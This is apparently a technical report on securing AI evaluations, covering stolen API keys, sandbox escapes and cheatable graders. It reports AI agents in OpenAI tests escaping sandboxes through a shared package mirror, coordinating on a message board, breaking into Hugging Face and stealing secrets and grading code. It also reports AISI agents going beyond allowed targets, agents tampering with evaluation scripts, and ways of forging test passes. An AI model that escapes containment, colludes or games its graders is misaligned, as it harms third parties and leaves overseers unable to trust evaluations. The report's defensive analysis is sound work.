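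Narrow permissions limit what a thief can do in that time. A gateway can help by giving each evaluation a virtual key for one model with a small budget, so the harness never holds the provider's key. But the LiteLLM flaws could let a user on a vulnerable gateway widen their own permissions, which makes a gateway a weak barrier between public and unreleased models. Unreleased models need their own provider keys on a separate gateway that staff without clearance can't reach over the network. Running two gateways doubles the upgrades, and people may still put data on the wrong side of the separation, as METR did with its transcript database.

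The cost of a stolen key is roughly the thief's rate of spending multiplied by the time until someone revokes the key, and spending alerts shorten that time. Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026) describes a small Mexican company that normally spent about $180 a month on AI. Someone using a stolen key ran up about $82,000 in roughly two days, or about $1,700 an hour. At that rate, a $100 alert would have triggered within four minutes if the provider's billing data were up to date. A daily summary might not have arrived until about $40,000 had been spent.

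A fixed threshold works less well for an organisation like METR, where a large evaluation can look like theft. Such a team can compare each key's use with its evaluation schedule and raise an alarm if a key is used when it has no evaluation running. A hard limit is safer than an alert because it works without anyone having to respond, but it may also stop a legitimate run just before it finishes. Neither a spending limit nor a spending alert would catch a thief who wants information, since a few hundred answers from an unreleased model might cost only a few dollars.

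After a key is exposed, the team has to replace it and confirm that the old one no longer works. Jensen and Wang trace LiteLLM's October compromise to a master key that had not been revoked. Trying the old key and checking that the server refuses it takes seconds. Teams often put off revoking a key because they don't know which programs use it, so they should keep a record of this in advance. If an attacker may already have the key, it is better to revoke it first and repair the broken programs afterwards.

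If an intruder has run code on a gateway, issuing new keys doesn't undo any changes the intruder made there. Obsidian Security recommends reviewing every administrator account, guardrail and callback. LiteLLM's administration page doesn't show callbacks loaded from the settings file, so staff have to inspect that file and compare the installed code with a trusted copy. Rebuilding the gateway from a trusted image is often quicker, and the team should issue the new keys only after that.

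### Checking which model answered

Most replies include the name of the model that produced them, but a gateway can change that name as easily as the rest of the reply. To confirm which model replied, the harness needs evidence the gateway can't alter.

After a run, the team can compare the harness's log with the provider's own count of requests and tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) for each model. If the gateway sent a quarter of the tasks elsewhere, the provider's count will be lower than the harness's. Counts won't reveal an answer that the gateway rewrote after the provider sent it. To make that detectable, the provider has to keep the text of each reply or, if the customer has asked it not to, a hash. The team must fetch these records with a credential that isn't on the gateway.

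A laboratory testing its own model can also check whether the answers came from that model. It loads the weights on a separate machine and calculates how probable the model was to give each answer in a random sample from the harness's log. Text from a different model will usually score lower, although a close relative, such as a slightly earlier version, may be hard to tell apart. If a quarter of the answers came from elsewhere and the test recognised all of them, a sample of ten would reveal at least one about 94% of the time. If an attacker changed only one answer in 200, a sample of that size would reveal a change about 5% of the time. Teams should therefore check every answer on the few tasks that could decide whether a model is released.

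For stronger protection, the provider could digitally sign each reply together with the request and the exact model version, and the harness could verify the signature before grading. Providers would have to offer this, and gateways would have to pass on the signed original as well as their converted copy. Until then, a laboratory can let the harness call the provider directly for its most important evaluations. Those runs would not be covered by the gateway's budgets or central log, and the harness would have to hold a real provider key. That key should cover only the model under test and expire when the run ends.

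## Sandboxes and the services they share

Calling a provider directly shows which model wrote an answer, but not what the model did to get it. In a test of hacking skill, the laboratory has to assume that the model will try every route its sandbox allows, including those that lead outside the test.

### What a sandbox separates

Many sandboxes are containers. A container is a group of programs that runs on the host machine's operating system but can access only its own files and processes. The kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces this separation. All the containers on a machine share one kernel, so a flaw in it can let a program in one container take over the whole machine. Containers remain popular because they start almost instantly and use little memory, which matters to a laboratory that runs thousands at once.

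A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on simulated hardware. An attacker who takes over that kernel must still break the hypervisor, the program that provides the simulated hardware, and a hypervisor usually gives attackers fewer ways in than a shared kernel does. Virtual machines need more memory and start more slowly, though stripped-down versions called microVMs reduce both the memory use and the startup time.

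Either kind of sandbox needs a firewall to control what the code inside can reach over the network. The strictest common setting is an allowlist, which permits connections to a few named destinations and blocks all others. Someone has to add each new destination, so busy teams are tempted to add entries that are broader than they need.

An allowlist restricts only the services a sandbox contacts directly. Suppose a sandbox is allowed to contact only an internal package mirror, which can fetch packages from the internet. If code in the sandbox can get the mirror to request any web address, the sandbox effectively has internet access, and the firewall's log shows only permitted connections. The mirror can also link the sandboxes that share it. If each one can write files there and read the others' files, they can exchange messages, so a single writable service could connect all 719,400 pairs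 among 1,200 sandboxes.

A service that every sandbox can reach is part of the trust boundary, even if its designers never thought of it as a security tool. A safer design splits the package mirror across two machines. One downloads approved packages from the internet. The other, which can't open outside connections, serves them to the sandboxes as read-only files. The drawback is that an agent can't install a new package until somebody has approved it.

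### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

In May 2026 an agent in an OpenAI training run received a spreadsheet task that referred to files on Google Drive. It had no internet access, so it couldn't do the task. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the agent tried to reach the files through the internal package mirror, one of the few things its sandbox could contact. The attempt failed but left a file behind. Four days later another agent left a note on the mirror asking whether anyone had a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the mirror as a message board.

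The agents did not have to break in to use the message board, because OpenAI had given them a shared login to the mirror for installing packages. The mirror ran Artifactory, a commercial product. By 26 May, agents had also found a flaw that let them send internet requests through the mirror. A month later, agents taking ExploitGym, a test of their ability to exploit software flaws, gained administrator rights on the mirror.

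The agents' traffic crashed the mirror on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, removed the shared login from new runs, blocked the flaws it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again just after midnight on 8 July. They soon had a new message board too, which needed only the minimal permissions for installing packages. On 9 July an agent took over the virtual machine that hosted its sandbox and tried to reach the internet from there. OpenAI's network controls blocked the attempt, so the agent went through the mirror.

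METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, which should have had no contact with each other. About 1,200 of them used the main message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The attack began with 14 working Hugging Face logins that an agent found in a public dataset and posted on the board. Between 11 and 13 July, agents used these logins and previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software to run commands on 41 of the company's production servers and copy four private code repositories. They went from running code on a single server to high-level control across several clusters in under 13 hours.

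The large number of agents made an escape more likely. If, for illustration, each agent had an independent one-in-ten-thousand chance of escaping, the chance that at least one of 20,000 would succeed is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. The message board then let the rest use whatever the first one had found.

Impossible tasks gave the agents a reason to look for workarounds. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, because they already had a way to produce the answers but believed the scorer would reject them as cheating. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that its version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents gained nothing from the attack.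 Early reports, including Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, had said that the agents wanted to steal the answers.

METR's figures are approximate. Its three-person team, which included one person from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely on AI agents to read most of the roughly 1,300 very long transcripts. The team did not examine the earlier training runs or the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, for which OpenAI's account is the main evidence.

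### Agents inside OpenAI's own systems

That later attack matters more for whether evaluations can be trusted. OpenAI treats it as separate from the chain of events that led to Hugging Face.

The incident started on 9 July, when agents exploited an unknown flaw in the mirror to store their own container image under the name of a trusted test image. If the test system had used that name to start a new target machine, the agents would have controlled the machine they were supposed to break into. OpenAI confirmed the substitution but found no evidence that any machine loaded the false image. This was a supply chain attack by the model under test. As with LiteLLM's images, specifying each image by its digest would defend against it.

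On 19 July, agents running a different unreleased model found a stolen signing key in a part of the mirror that anyone could read. They used it to make themselves administrators again, then took control of a cluster of research machines. Agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. One agent also replaced the connection points of a live test machine with its own. OpenAI later said that five agents had changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code, according to a statement quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #195* (November 2026). The August report doesn't mention the grading code.

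An agent with this kind of access might be able to forge its own grade. A laboratory should therefore keep its graders and their settings on machines that have separate credentials and that the sandbox cluster can't reach. This makes evaluations slower and more awkward to run, because the harness has to pass results between the cluster and those machines.

### What failed in architecture and detection

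OpenAI sensibly controlled each container's network access separately from the container itself. The blocked attempt on 9 July suggests that the direct controls worked. The weak point was the mirror, which accepted files from every agent and had its own internet connection. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, adds that the shared login undermined the separation between containers, because the mirror couldn't distinguish between agents. When one agent found a way to turn that login into administrator access, any other could do the same.

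Horatau also blames the clean-up after the first compromise for leaving the signing key where agents could find it. But according to OpenAI's timeline, agents stole the key on 13 July, a week after the clean-up. It was probably still there on the 19th because nobody had noticed the theft, so better detection would have helped more than a more careful clean-up.

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents sooner.

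| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet | The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know how serious this was |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged scanning of the internal network | On-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and let the test continue |
| 5 July | Staff found an administrator-level break-in on the crashed mirror | OpenAI rebuilt the mirror and resumed testing two days later |
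| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual use of the mirror's credentials | Staff began stopping the tests after 5 hours and 34 minutes |

On 27 June the tool worked and the staff correctly identified the source, but they then made the wrong decision, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Unusual activity is normal in a hacking test, so it is easy to dismiss, much as METR's staff overlooked the theft of their key. A written rule would have been more reliable than judgement. For example, any contact between sandboxes, or any scan outside the test network, could stop the run until someone explains it. Researchers would lose some harmless runs this way.

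Much of the damage on 19 July resulted from the delay after the alert. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, but staff did not begin stopping the runs until 17:37. In between, agents read the stored secrets at about 14:43 and took over the test machine's connection points at 17:00. An automatic stop within an hour of the alert would have prevented both.

OpenAI also had monitors that checked models' chains of thought for signs of misbehaviour, but it didn't run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI improved the monitors using lessons from this incident. An alert would also have helped only if it had received a better response than the one on 27 June.

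### An ordinary failure or a new threat

Horatau sees the incident as an operational failure that any security engineer would recognise. Browser designers have long assumed that attackers will eventually break the sandbox, so they add more layers to limit the damage. OpenAI gave a model trained to find flaws access to a shared server with an internet connection, and relied on the server to withstand attack. On this view, the model's apparent abilities owe a great deal to its environment, since the agents could coordinate because OpenAI had given them somewhere to write.

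OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation, and says that defenders can no longer assume a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction. OpenAI has some reason to stress the novelty, since an unprecedented attack sounds more excusable than a badly placed server. But METR, which took no payment for its work, also found unusual behaviour. Agents divided up the research and reached milestones they couldn't have reached alone, partly because some ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk. Platformer reports that Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, learned that agents had volunteered to end their runs early to help others.

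Horatau is right about the cause. A mirror that agents couldn't write to, with no outside connection, would have closed the routes they used. But his argument explains the events inside OpenAI better than those at Hugging Face, because OpenAI didn't design Hugging Face's production systems, where the agents also found unknown flaws. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta have since said their models, too, hacked real systems during pre-release testing, so OpenAI's mistake may have been a common one.

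The traditional advice to plan for the sandbox failing still holds, but it may now fail soon after a repair. OpenAI fixed the mirror on 5 and 6 July, and by 8 July agents had found a different way through it. A security team that expects weeks between flaws will be too slow.

Some agents refused to join the attack, and one called it "clearly unethical" in its reasoning. OpenAI found that its models can be more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in ExploitGym when they run with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT. Such measures reduce the number of attempts, but testers often leave them out on purpose when measuring a model's maximum ability. A sandbox also has to contain the least cautious of tens of thousands of agents, so refusals by the others offer little protection.

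### OpenAI's repairs

OpenAI first removed the mirror from its research sandboxes and required every run in that environment to use a microVM. It then began adding two independent layers of network control, one around each sandbox and another around the cluster, so that breaking one layer doesn't open a path to the internet. It also set out to stop sandboxes and their supporting services from changing their own network rules.

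Monitoring now covers more of the research work. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes classifiers that inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the run unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the default of 27 June, when the run was allowed to continue.

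Despite these repairs, a model in training reached the internet on 20 September through a loophole involving DNS, the internet's address lookup. DNS is another shared service that designers may leave open without thinking of it as a way out, because many programs need it. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. Detection was much faster than in July, when agents were online for 11 days before an alert exposed them, but stopping the run now took longer than detecting the breach.

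OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, and has since cut off live internet access during their training. *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026) explains that the models now use a stored copy of the web. An agent can still practise searching and reading, but it can't log in to a stranger's account or send data out. OpenAI can also remove test answers and leaked passwords from the copy. However, a stored copy goes out of date and can't respond to an agent as a live site does, so it is a poor substitute for tasks such as filling in forms or using an online service. The copy is also a shared service, and agents must not be able to write to it.

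OpenAI then used its strongest models to attack the new boundaries. OpenAI's October account groups their findings into escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and communication between tasks that should have been isolated. These are the same three kinds of failure as in July, even though OpenAI had already strengthened the environment. It is far better to find them in a planned test than in another company's logs. But a test can't prove that no routes remain, and a future model may find one that today's models missed. The attacking models also need their own secure sandbox.

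OpenAI acknowledges much of this. In its technical report, it warns against assuming that any single control is fully robust. It also warns that gaps reappear as staff change a system, sometimes through several harmless-looking changes over a few days, so it plans to repeat the tests continuously. In August, OpenAI said it had not yet reached its goal of fully automatic shutdown for severe problems. By November, it had a central system that could stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. That would have saved most of the two and a half hours in September if someone had given the order promptly.

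### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a different problem because it deliberately gave its agents internet access for a test that began on 25 July. According to OpenAI, the agents had to break into three connected simulated networks and retrieve a final flag. They could use the live internet to download tools, as a human attacker would. Their instructions listed the networks they could attack and named several systems that were out of bounds.

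Agents went beyond those limits in a small number of runs. AISI identified 19 such events, two involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another laboratory's models. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says agents took sustained action against real people. The agents at OpenAI had to find a technical way past the network controls, whereas those at AISI already had an open internet connection, and written instructions were the main thing keeping them within the test. Instructions can guide a model, but they aren't a trust boundary because the model can ignore them.

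With support from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring evaluations as they run, and reassessed the design of the tests and their environments. Live monitoring matters most where some internet access remains, since staff may be able to stop an agent before it does much harm. Live monitoring requires people on duty during long runs, or an automatic stop that will sometimes interrupt a valid test.

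OpenAI's offline approach gives stronger protection than restricted access, because a live connection to even one outside service can become a route to others. But it would also remove part of what AISI's tests measure, since an agent that can't look up a newly published flaw or download a tool may seem less dangerous than it would be in a criminal's hands. As a compromise, evaluators could copy the necessary tools and documents into the simulated network beforehand and keep live access for the few tests that depend on it. The copying takes work, and evaluators have to guess what an agent will need.

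AISI describes its changes as the first phase of a longer effort. On 1 October it announced that it could resume most of its evaluations, which implies that some remained on hold.

### When a setup error changes the result

A sandbox can also distort a result when nothing attacks it or escapes from it. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that two OpenAI models had compromised AISI's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The network had no planted weakness, and both models did original security research to get through it. But a setup error had given them more starting access than intended.

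The models' success is still strong evidence of ability, and AISI considers that it supports OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber risk. But the success rate is harder to interpret, because the error gave the models a better starting position than the test specified. Repeating some runs with the correct access would show how much the error mattered. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, never beat this network, but the gap between it and the newer models is a fair measure of progress only if all three started with the same access.

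This error made the models look more capable, which is the less harmful direction for a safety decision. The opposite mistake is also easy to make. A missing tool or a blocked connection inside the test network could cause a dangerous model to fail, and evaluators might conclude that the model is safe. A short automatic check before each run can catch both kinds of error. It logs in with the agent's own credentials, tries a list of actions that should succeed and another of actions that should fail, and cancels the run if any result is wrong. The check would also reveal a sandbox that can write to a shared server or reach the internet, though someone has to update both lists whenever the test changes.

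## Evaluation harnesses and their graders

A correctly configured sandbox doesn't guarantee a correct score, because the harness still has to grade what the agent produced. If the task has one right answer, such as a hidden flag, the grader only needs to compare two pieces of text. Most programming tasks are harder to grade. When an agent has added a feature to a program, for example, the grader usually has to run the new version to check whether the feature works. This means running code the agent wrote, often next to the tests, the expected answers and the file that will hold the score.

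When a grader runs code that an agent submitted, the code can influence its own grade. It might change the tests, or report that they passed when they never ran, even though the agent may have stopped working by then. Grading the code without running it would avoid this danger, but reading a program is a poor way to find out whether it works.

### Eight kinds of flaw

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews known cases of agents gaining points without doing the task, and sorts the causes into eight classes. For each class, the table gives a description, an example from a public benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), and a fix.

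| Flaw | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The agent and the grader share an environment | SWE-bench Verified runs the agent's code and the tests in one container | Grade outside the agent's environment |
| The agent can reach the answers | NetArena published 5,000 questions with their answers in its code repository | Keep answers off every machine and site the agent can reach |
| The grader executes the agent's answer | AgentBench's database test runs some answers as Python code | Read answers only as plain data |
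| The answer can give orders to a judge model | WebArena puts the answer into the judge's prompt without marking where it starts and ends | Mark the answer clearly and check the verdict against fixed rules |
| Text matching is too loose | Some WebArena tasks accept any answer that contains the right word or number | Require a near-exact match for short answers |
| The scoring logic has gaps | MLE-bench gives no score when its scoring code crashes, and later steps don't count this as a failure | Make every missing score visible and decide in advance how to count it |
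| The grader trusts output that the agent can forge | FrontierSWE reads the score from a file in a folder where the agent can write | Calculate the score where the agent cannot write |
| The agent has more permissions than it needs | AgentBench's database test runs with administrator rights and can control the host's containers | Grant only the permissions the task requires |

Some of these flaws do far more damage than others. Loose matching may affect a single task, but a shared environment usually exposes the whole benchmark. Excessive permissions rarely break a benchmark on their own, but they make other flaws worse. In AgentBench, for example, a model that got its answer executed as code could then have taken control of the host machine.

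Wang and colleagues also turned the classes into a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions for benchmark designers. One of the easiest checks is to run an agent that returns only empty answers. If it earns points on any task, the scoring has a flaw.

### What BenchJack found

Going through the checklist by hand takes time, and designers would have to repeat it for every new version. Wang and colleagues therefore built BenchJack, a program that guides a coding agent through the audit. The agent first maps how the benchmark calculates its score and where the tested model's output enters that calculation. It then searches for the eight kinds of flaw. Finally, it writes and runs an exploit to confirm the flaws.

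The exploit had to start the benchmark the official way and could use only information and actions available to a model under test. Without these rules, the audit would have shown very little, since anyone who controls a harness can make it print a perfect score.

BenchJack audited ten popular benchmarks that test programming, web browsing, desktop software and command-line work. It found 219 flaws and produced a working exploit for each benchmark. On nine of them, the exploit earned a near-perfect score without solving a single task. On the tenth, AgentBench, which mixes several kinds of task, the exploit worked on the database tasks.

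These results show what an attacker could do, not how many published scores are wrong, but at least one published score did benefit from such a flaw. The developers of IQuest-Coder-V1, a programming model, claimed a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. According to Wang and colleagues, the model got about a quarter of its correct answers by copying the official solutions from the project's history. If it had failed those tasks instead, it would have scored about 61%.

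The team then had another coding agent repair the benchmarks. After one round of repairs, the original exploits almost stopped working. But BenchJack found new exploits in the repaired versions, and the share of tasks it could cheat on fell by more than half in only four benchmarks, none of which had fatal design flaws: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. Three rounds of attack and repair brought the share below 10% in all four and to zero in WebArena and OSWorld. A more capable auditor might still find exploits in those two that BenchJack missed.

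Repairs of this kind didn't secure SWE-bench Verified or Terminal-Bench, whose graders depend on an environment that the agent's code can change. Each repair blocked one method of attack without changing that design.

### Why SWE-bench should not believe its test reports

SWE-bench gives an agent a real bug report from an open-source project, and the agent must write a patch, a set of changes to the project's code. The harness applies the patch in a container, runs the project's tests there and reads the results from the log.

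Before the tests start, the harness restores the official test files, so an agent gains nothing by editing them. But the harness doesn't remove other files that the patch added. The test runner automatically loads certain configuration files, and one of these can change how it reports each result. Wang and colleagues used nine lines of code to turn failures into passes on almost every task, without fixing any of the bugs.

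Deleting added configuration files would block this trick. But the agent has also just changed the project's own code, which runs inside the test program and could falsify the results from there. In *Who Grades the Agent?*, Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026) point to a comment in the SWE-bench harness acknowledging that a patch can print false passes. The harness catches these only if the test command also ends with an error.

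The design error is accepting a verdict from a place the agent's code controls. The harness should instead collect the actual results from the agent's program, such as the number it calculated, and compare them with the right answers somewhere that code doesn't control.

### Locking the evaluator

In some tasks, the grader doesn't need to run the agent's program. For example, an agent that trains a small model can hand over the model for the grader to test. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) studies how often agents interfere with the scoring of such tasks, and the overhead of stopping them.

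The agents had to improve models that predicted credit risk, classified small images or classified sentences by sentiment. Each agent had a training script and an evaluation script in its workspace and could edit both. The researchers told it to improve the score and did not suggest cheating. They logged its edits and recorded which files the training code read.

One experiment compared two defences with an unrestricted workspace. The first defence calculated the score with a clean copy of the evaluation code, stored outside the workspace. The second stopped the training code from reading the test data. A scripted attacker that tried both to tamper with the evaluation code and to read the test data succeeded in every unrestricted run. Each defence alone blocked only one of these kinds of cheating. With both in place, the attacker failed in all 240 runs.

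Agents working normally tampered with the evaluation in about half of their runs, but they never tried to read the test data. Locking the evaluator completely removed the effect of the tampering. This was almost guaranteed, because the harness no longer used the agent's version of the evaluator. The increase in running time is a more useful result. Locking the evaluator raised the median running time by 25 to 31% for these agents, partly because they triggered more evaluations. With an agent that made no changes, using both defences added only about 2%.

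The tampering rate is weak evidence about today's best models. The study used two small models, TinyLlama and an older Qwen model. Atinafu and Cohen also counted every edit to the evaluation script as a tampering attempt, including any that an agent made by mistake. And the rate combines two versions of the agent, one of which may have tampered much more than the other.

A locked evaluator can still be unsafe if it opens a file from the agent. Zheng and colleagues repeatedly found graders that loaded agents' files in unsafe formats such as pickle, so the agent should submit its model as safetensors instead.

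### How SplitBench separates the tests from the answers

Even when the grader has to run the agent's program, it can keep the answers elsewhere. Houlamy and colleagues' SplitBench framework does this by giving each part of the harness only the access it needs.

One of their examples comes from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks. ABS is a small scripting language, and the agent has to add a new way of selecting parts of a text. With a step of two, for instance, the language should select every second letter, so "abcdef" should become "ace". In the original benchmark, one test file contains the input, the right answer and the comparison, and it runs alongside the agent's code. SplitBench divides the work into four steps:

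1. The agent changes the language's source code in its own environment, without access to the hidden tests. It can try out examples, but they don't count towards the score.
2. When the agent has finished, SplitBench shuts down that environment and copies the changed source files onto a clean version of the project. It leaves behind the agent's test files, its compiled programs and everything outside the project folder.
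3. SplitBench starts a fresh test environment with no network connection. A small program there, the adapter, receives the input "abcdef" with a step of two, runs it through the agent's version of ABS and returns the result.
4. A trusted grader outside the test environment compares the result with "ace" and decides whether it passes.

SplitBench then destroys the test environment. The task has 109 inputs in four groups, and each group gets a new environment so that one test can't affect another.

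Even if the agent's code takes full control of the test environment and can send the grader anything, a message that all tests passed is useless because the grader checks a returned value. The code has to return "ace" without having received the answer, and the simplest way to do that is usually to implement the feature. The code can't get help from the agent, because the agent has already stopped and the environment has no network.

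The grader must also be protected from what the agent's code returns. In an early version of one task, the grader used a number from the agent's code to decide how much memory to reserve, so a huge number could have exhausted the host machine's memory. SplitBench now limits every grader's memory and accepts only short replies in a fixed format. If the agent's code crashes or takes too long, it fails the test.

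### Converting existing benchmarks

A laboratory can use SplitBench without writing new tasks. Houlamy and colleagues had AI agents convert two existing benchmarks, and 180 of the 202 tasks worked (112 of 113 from DeepSWE and 68 of 89 from Terminal-Bench 2.0). SplitBench's design ruled out 14 of the remaining 22. Some of these set a speed target or asked for a running server, which SplitBench can't copy as a set of files.

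For each task, one agent rewrote the grading and another looked for mistakes. The second agent found a security problem in 67 of the conversions. At public prices, the conversions would have cost about $3,000, or typically $10 per task.

To check that the converted tasks still measured the same thing, the researchers graded the same work with both SplitBench and the original graders. The two agreed in 1,356 of 1,374 comparisons, or 98.7%. In five of the 18 disagreements, the original grader had passed work even though its tests had crashed. In 12 others, the agent had changed or added test files, which SplitBench ignores. The last involved a program that sometimes passed and sometimes failed. The comparison leaves out five tasks that the researchers couldn't grade both ways, and seven attempts that a conversion error kept SplitBench from grading.

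### Which attacks SplitBench stopped

During conversion, the agents also wrote 429 attacks on the grading. The original graders accepted 230 of them, which shows how easy those graders are to fool. SplitBench accepted none, but this is weaker evidence that it is hard to fool, because the researchers included a conversion only after it had rejected every attack written for it.

In a later, harder test, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to pass each task without solving it, once with a general description of SplitBench and once with the grader's code as well. It never had the hidden answers.

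| Result | Description only | Description and grader's code |
|---|---|---|
| Completed attempts | 139 | 168 |
| Rejected | 117 (84%) | 126 (75%) |
| Passed because the task's tests were weak | 14 | 33 |
| Passed with answers that were already public | 7 | 5 |
| Passed with a faked implementation | 0 | 3 |
| Passed because of a conversion error | 1 | 1 |
| Passed through a flaw in SplitBench | 0 | 0 |

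The faked implementations show a limit of judging only results. In one task, the agent had to add certain statistics to a software library. The attacker's code passed each request to another library that already calculated those statistics. The values were correct, so the grader accepted them, although the agent hadn't written the feature.

A careful human reader could have caught both conversion errors. One was in a chess task, where a comment in the grader's code revealed the expected answer.

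The zero in the last row doesn't cover every kind of attack. The researchers told the attacker not to break out of its container or attack SplitBench's network controls, and the model's own safeguards stopped another 53 attempts. SplitBench runs on ordinary containers, so agents like those in OpenAI's July incident might reach the answers by attacking the shared kernel. Houlamy and colleagues note that virtual machines could replace the containers without changing the rest of the design.

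In 87 of the DeepSWE tasks, SplitBench still relies on the original test program's report on whether old features work, because checking them properly could mean rewriting thousands of tests. An agent could use this to hide damage to an old feature, but it would still have to produce correct results for the new one.

### Why weak tests remain a problem

Most of the attacks that got past SplitBench exploited the tasks themselves. In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent has to count the tokens in a dataset and write the total to a file. The test checks only that the right number appears somewhere in the file, so the attacker wrote every number below ten million to it. SplitBench kept the answer secret and ran the test as written, but this did not protect against a flaw in the test.

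Other tasks had similar gaps. Two image tasks accepted a single-pixel image. Another task asked for a program in two programming languages, but its grader tested the program on only three fixed inputs, so a table of three answers was enough to pass.

On at least 34 of the 180 tasks, weak tests accept submissions that don't solve the task. An agent that solved nothing could therefore score about 19% by exploiting all of these tests. The original graders also accepted 40 of the 47 attempts that passed this way. Weak tests do even more harm if a laboratory also uses them as training rewards.

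Keeping the grader's code secret helps a little, since an attacker could beat 20 of the 34 tasks only after reading it. But many benchmarks publish their tests, and a model may have seen them in training. It is better to use more inputs, choose some at random when grading starts, and check the whole answer. A stricter test may reject a correct solution that the test's author didn't expect, so somebody has to try it on several correct solutions first.

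Designers can also have an agent look for weaknesses in a benchmark before they release it. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) suggests setting a budget for this. If an agent instructed to cheat can't break the benchmark for, say, $10,000, and other agents can solve the tasks for less, then a high score probably reflects real ability. A laboratory would need to repeat the test with each stronger model, because a stronger model will be better at finding weaknesses on the same budget.

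Abdelnabi and colleagues also argue that a hacking test has to be more secure than the systems the agent is supposed to attack. Otherwise, a skilled agent may find it easier to break into the grader than to do the task. This standard is hard to meet when the target is, for example, a cryptographic library that experts have checked for years.

### Where four harnesses do their grading

SplitBench is new, and most laboratories use other harnesses. Houlamy and colleagues compared several of these. The table shows where four common harnesses run the agent's code for grading and where they determine the result. Harbor, the framework behind Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE, appears twice because it offers two arrangements.

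| Harness | Where the agent's code runs during grading | Where the harness decides the result |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Usually in the sandbox where the agent worked | In Inspect's own process, outside the sandbox |
| SWE-bench | In a fresh container, after the harness applies the patch | From a test log written in that container |
| METR's Task Standard | In the agent's container | In the same container, under a separate user account |
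| Harbor, shared | In the agent's container | In the same container |
| Harbor, separate | In a new container that receives selected files | In the new container |

Inspect is the closest of these to SplitBench because its scorer runs outside the sandbox. The scorer is safe when it only compares text, as in the flag exercise. When it has to run the agent's code, it normally runs it among files and tools the agent may have changed. A team can fix this by writing a scorer that copies the agent's work into a fresh sandbox, runs it there and compares the results outside it. This takes extra code, and the team has to list every file the solution needs.

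Harbor's default setup gives the agent's code the most opportunity to interfere. According to Harbor's documentation, task authors should write a test script that saves the score in a file inside the environment. In May, Harbor (2026) added an option to grade in a separate sandbox. Harbor copies only the files that the task's author has listed into this sandbox, which keeps out leftover programs and altered tools but also prevents Harbor from checking a running server this way.

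Harbor's separate sandbox still runs the agent's code where it calculates the score. Houlamy and colleagues cite an experiment by Zeng and colleagues, who moved the grader into a clean container and repeatedly strengthened it. An attacker who could read the grader's code still succeeded in 63% of attempts.

In October 2026, Harbor proposed running submitted code under a restricted user account within the grading container. This needs fewer containers than SplitBench and should be easier to add to existing tasks. However, the answers stay in the same container, so only the operating system's file permissions protect them. Each task's author also has to opt in.

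Harnesses also need a rule for when grading fails. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* for Inspect distinguishes a wrong answer from a technical fault, such as a dead container or a judge model that gives no verdict. The distinction affects the score. For example, if a model solves 40 of 100 tasks and its code crashes the grader on another 40, leaving out the crashed tasks raises the score from 40% to 67%.

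SplitBench prevents this by counting a crash in the test environment as a failure. That is sensible when a high score is the goal, but in a test for dangerous abilities it could make a capable model look safe. A laboratory running such a test should report crashes separately and find out what caused them before relying on the score.

### What BenchShield detects

Even a well-protected grader with good tests may check only the finished work. In the telecom task described earlier, one agent copied the answers from a public repository. Another agent did the same task properly, and both received full marks. They differed in how they had worked, which the grader couldn't have detected from their answers.

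BenchShield, Zheng and colleagues' system, looks for such differences by recording what happens throughout a run. It checks whether the agent saw hidden material, changed the grader's files or passed on anything it shouldn't have. It also checks whether the score came from a trusted source, whether crashes counted as passes and whether anything leaked from one run to another. Finally, AI auditors judge whether the agent completed the task as intended.

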